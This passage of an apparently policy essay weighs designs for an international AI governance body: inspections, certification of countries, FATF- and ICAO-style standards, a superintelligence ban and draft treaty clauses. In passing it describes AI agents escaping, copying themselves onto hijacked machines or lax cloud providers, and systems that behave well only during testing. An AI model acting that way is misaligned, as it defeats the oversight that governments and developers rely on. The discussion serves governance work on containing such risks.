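That advantage shrinks as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, reaching the same ability will take about 1/81 of the operations after four years, and the site with 1,000 chips could finish in five weeks. Inspectors would then have to visit far more places or accept catching only the newest and largest models.

The newsletter Regroup Playbook considers nuclear-style verification nearly impossible for AI because people can easily copy and modify software. Ho and colleagues are more hopeful because large training runs still need a lot of hardware, and automated monitoring might check them without revealing secrets. Both views are reasonable, since the first is mainly about copies and the second about training. Inspecting data centres would work better for AI-accelerated research than for replication on hijacked machines.

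North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later. The IAEA could only report the matter to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. But the United States or China could veto sanctions against itself.

**Common standards.** ICAO's members agree on technical standards, which fill 19 annexes to its founding convention, and national regulators enforce them. Regroup Playbook traces this arrangement to a dispute in 1944, when the United States wanted open competition in the air and the United Kingdom wanted an international authority to allocate routes and set fares. The negotiators left routes and fares to deals between pairs of countries, but agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. An AI body could similarly leave export controls and access to chips to other talks.

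In aviation, pilots and airlines can report near misses without fear that someone will use the report against them in court, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Developers might disclose more about escaped agents on similar terms. But safety and competition are harder to separate in AI, because a developer may lose its lead if a rule delays its model's release. Airlines can adopt a common format for weather reports without that risk.

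Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's laws and regulators meet an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialized chips.

How much a country loses by refusing certification depends on how much trade the certified countries control. If meeting the standard costs a developer 5% of its revenue and certified countries provide 30% of its sales, the developer has good reason to press its own government for certification. If they provide only 3%, it may prefer to lose those sales. The ban also hurts the countries that impose it, because they give up products that their rivals can still buy. Unlike an ordinary import rule, certification can cover models that developers use only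 internally, since the standard can require a country to regulate them.

The Financial Action Task Force is a small club that the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty. Experts from other countries review how well each state follows the task force's recommendations, and the task force publishes lists of states with serious weaknesses. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that being on its "grey list" reduces capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the club follow its standards because they see doing so as in their own interest.

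The club is powerful because its members host the banks that everyone else needs. In AI, the countries with the most influence over others also host the developers that create the risk, so a club could easily be strict with outsiders and lenient with its own members. It would be better suited to dealing with AI agents that copy themselves. Such an agent will look for cloud providers that ask customers few questions, and a public list of countries that tolerate these providers might persuade those countries to tighten their rules.

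Common standards backed by certification look like the most workable basis for a new body, with inspections only at the largest data centres. Governments would enforce the standards themselves, and certification would give hesitant governments a reason to join.

### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the histories of trade, environmental and other agreements to see whether AI should have one main institution.

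The arguments for a central body are that it would have more power and be cheaper to take part in. It can settle conflicts between rules, which separate treaties often fail to do. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of chemicals that spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took decades to correct this. Poorer states and campaign groups can also follow one forum more cheaply than ten. The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how far a central body's power can extend, since fear of breaching its rules has kept trade measures out of environmental treaties. Plans to enforce AI standards through import bans will meet the same obstacle.

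Central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Lobbyists can also focus their efforts on a single institution, and a prominent failure could discredit better proposals for years.

States also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. An AI body that accepted empty rules to attract the United States could still end up without it as a member.

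Cihon and colleagues found that two other considerations could count for or against putting governance under a single body. States can move an issue to whichever forum suits them, which has produced both progress and delay. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and got a ban elsewhere, while rich countries moved intellectual property talks between organizations until they got the terms they wanted. Separate bodies can also coordinate by themselves, but in trade this took decades.

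"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020) concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, it advised observers to monitor whether existing bodies were contradicting each other, cooperating and filling gaps. Six years later, there are many more forums and more cooperation, but no international body has gained a right of access to AI developers. This is fairly strong evidence that the system is not closing that gap by itself. That evidence supports a central body for access and emergencies, but it is much weaker support for one in health, aviation or copyright, where several institutions can continue to work in parallel.

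The Advisory Body recommended starting with light institutions. Its seven recommendations in 2024 included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue" between them. It mentioned the practical difficulty of building anything larger, and said its judgment might change if the risks became more acute.

Starting with a light arrangement was sensible in 2024, and the panel has since proved useful. But that arrangement can become permanent unless states agree in advance on what would justify the next step. The risks have become more acute since 2024, yet nobody has a duty to reopen the question.

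### The American refusal and the case for a ban

The United States rejects global governance of AI, and its September accord with technology executives relies mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times notes. Even a resolution on the UN's AI forums drew 57 votes against in November.

The United States has good reasons for its position. Voters can replace a national government that regulates badly, but not an international secretariat. Inspectors might also pass technical secrets to rivals, a concern Ho and colleagues take seriously. The June export order showed how quickly the United States can act against its own developers.

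These reasons are strong objections to a global regulator that licenses models, but much weaker objections to a duty to warn other countries about an escaped agent, because Americans could also be victims of an escaped Chinese agent. The United States and China both let the IAEA inspect selected civilian nuclear sites under voluntary agreements, though the American agreement excludes anything of direct national security significance. A similar arrangement for data centres would leave out some dangerous work but would show that inspection of the two leading AI powers is legally possible.

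Others consider all the designs above too weak. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, then drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the treaty would forbid much of what leading developers already do.

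The argument for a ban starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people. If so, a body that allows such systems once they pass a test will eventually approve one that behaves well only during testing. A ban would also be easier to verify than safe behaviour, because inspectors would measure the size of a training run rather than judge the resulting model. A state that won a race to an uncontrollable system would suffer along with everyone else, so rivals have a common interest in stopping.

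The main weakness is that many governments and researchers do not accept the starting claim. If they are right, a ban would delay medical and scientific benefits. The limit would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved, so it would gradually affect ordinary research. Someone would have to enforce it against two nuclear powers with Security Council vetoes.

A ban on superintelligence would need many of the same tools as a more permissive regime: records of chips, access to large data centres and a rule on what happens after a violation. So governments that disagree about a ban could still develop these tools together.

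### How long it could take

The IAEA, ICAO and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which rich oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil shock, give a rough idea of how long it takes to set up an international body. The table applies their pace to a process that began with the Barbados appeal. Its last column shows how much more efficient algorithms would become over that time if efficiency tripled every year.

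| Body | Start and founding | Months | Same pace from November 2026 | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Oil embargo in October 1973, agreement in November 1974 | 13 | December 2027 | About 3 times |
| ICAO | Chicago conference in November 1944, treaty in force in April 1947 | 29 | April 2029 | About 14 times |
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's speech in December 1953, statute in force in July 1957 | 44 | July 2030 | About 56 times |

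The International Energy Agency was set up fastest because its 16 founding countries had the same problem and placed it inside the OECD, which already had offices, staff and rules. They also began applying the agreement before their parliaments had ratified it. France, which disliked the plan, stayed out until 1992.

ICAO had many more members but kept to technical questions. A provisional organization started work in June 1945, only six months after the conference ended. The IAEA took longest because the United States and the Soviet Union both had to agree on an organization that could inspect nuclear plants. Its inspectors did not make their first visit until 1962, to a small reactor in Norway.

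An international body can be set up faster when it follows a shared shock, has few members and modest powers, and has an existing institution to host it. China's organization had some of these advantages, with a determined host and no reported inspection powers. A body with access to American and Chinese developers would have almost none of them, so the IAEA's pace is the most realistic of the three and may well be optimistic. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

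States can reduce the delay by starting with a provisional secretariat that receives incident reports while they negotiate its inspection powers. They should also put numerical thresholds in a technical annex rather than in the main treaty, so that members can update them by the IMO's method, which counts silence as consent.

### Five clauses for a founding text

The treaty's conditions for entry into force need care. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and it has still not taken effect. A similar condition in an AI treaty would let either country block it for everyone else. Without that condition, the treaty could take effect early but would not cover most developers at first. It seems better to start early and rely on certified markets to attract the rest, provided that nobody claims in the meantime that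 the risks are under control.

A founding text could answer the five questions as follows:

- **Subject:** The organization covers general-purpose models and agents above the capability or computing thresholds in its technical annex, from the start of training and including internal use, but does not judge the opinions they express.
- **Power:** Each member must put the organization's minimum safety standards into national law, and the organization certifies the members that enforce them.
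- **Access:** Inspectors may examine test results, agent logs and computing records at any covered developer or cloud provider in a member state, without the company's consent and under strict rules of confidentiality.
- **Trigger:** When a model crosses a threshold or a system acts outside its authorized environment, the member must notify the organization within 24 hours, and the organization must immediately warn every state at risk.
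- **Reach:** The treaty takes effect after 20 ratifications, and members admit covered models to their markets only from certified countries, with special terms for any host state that accepts inspection before it joins.
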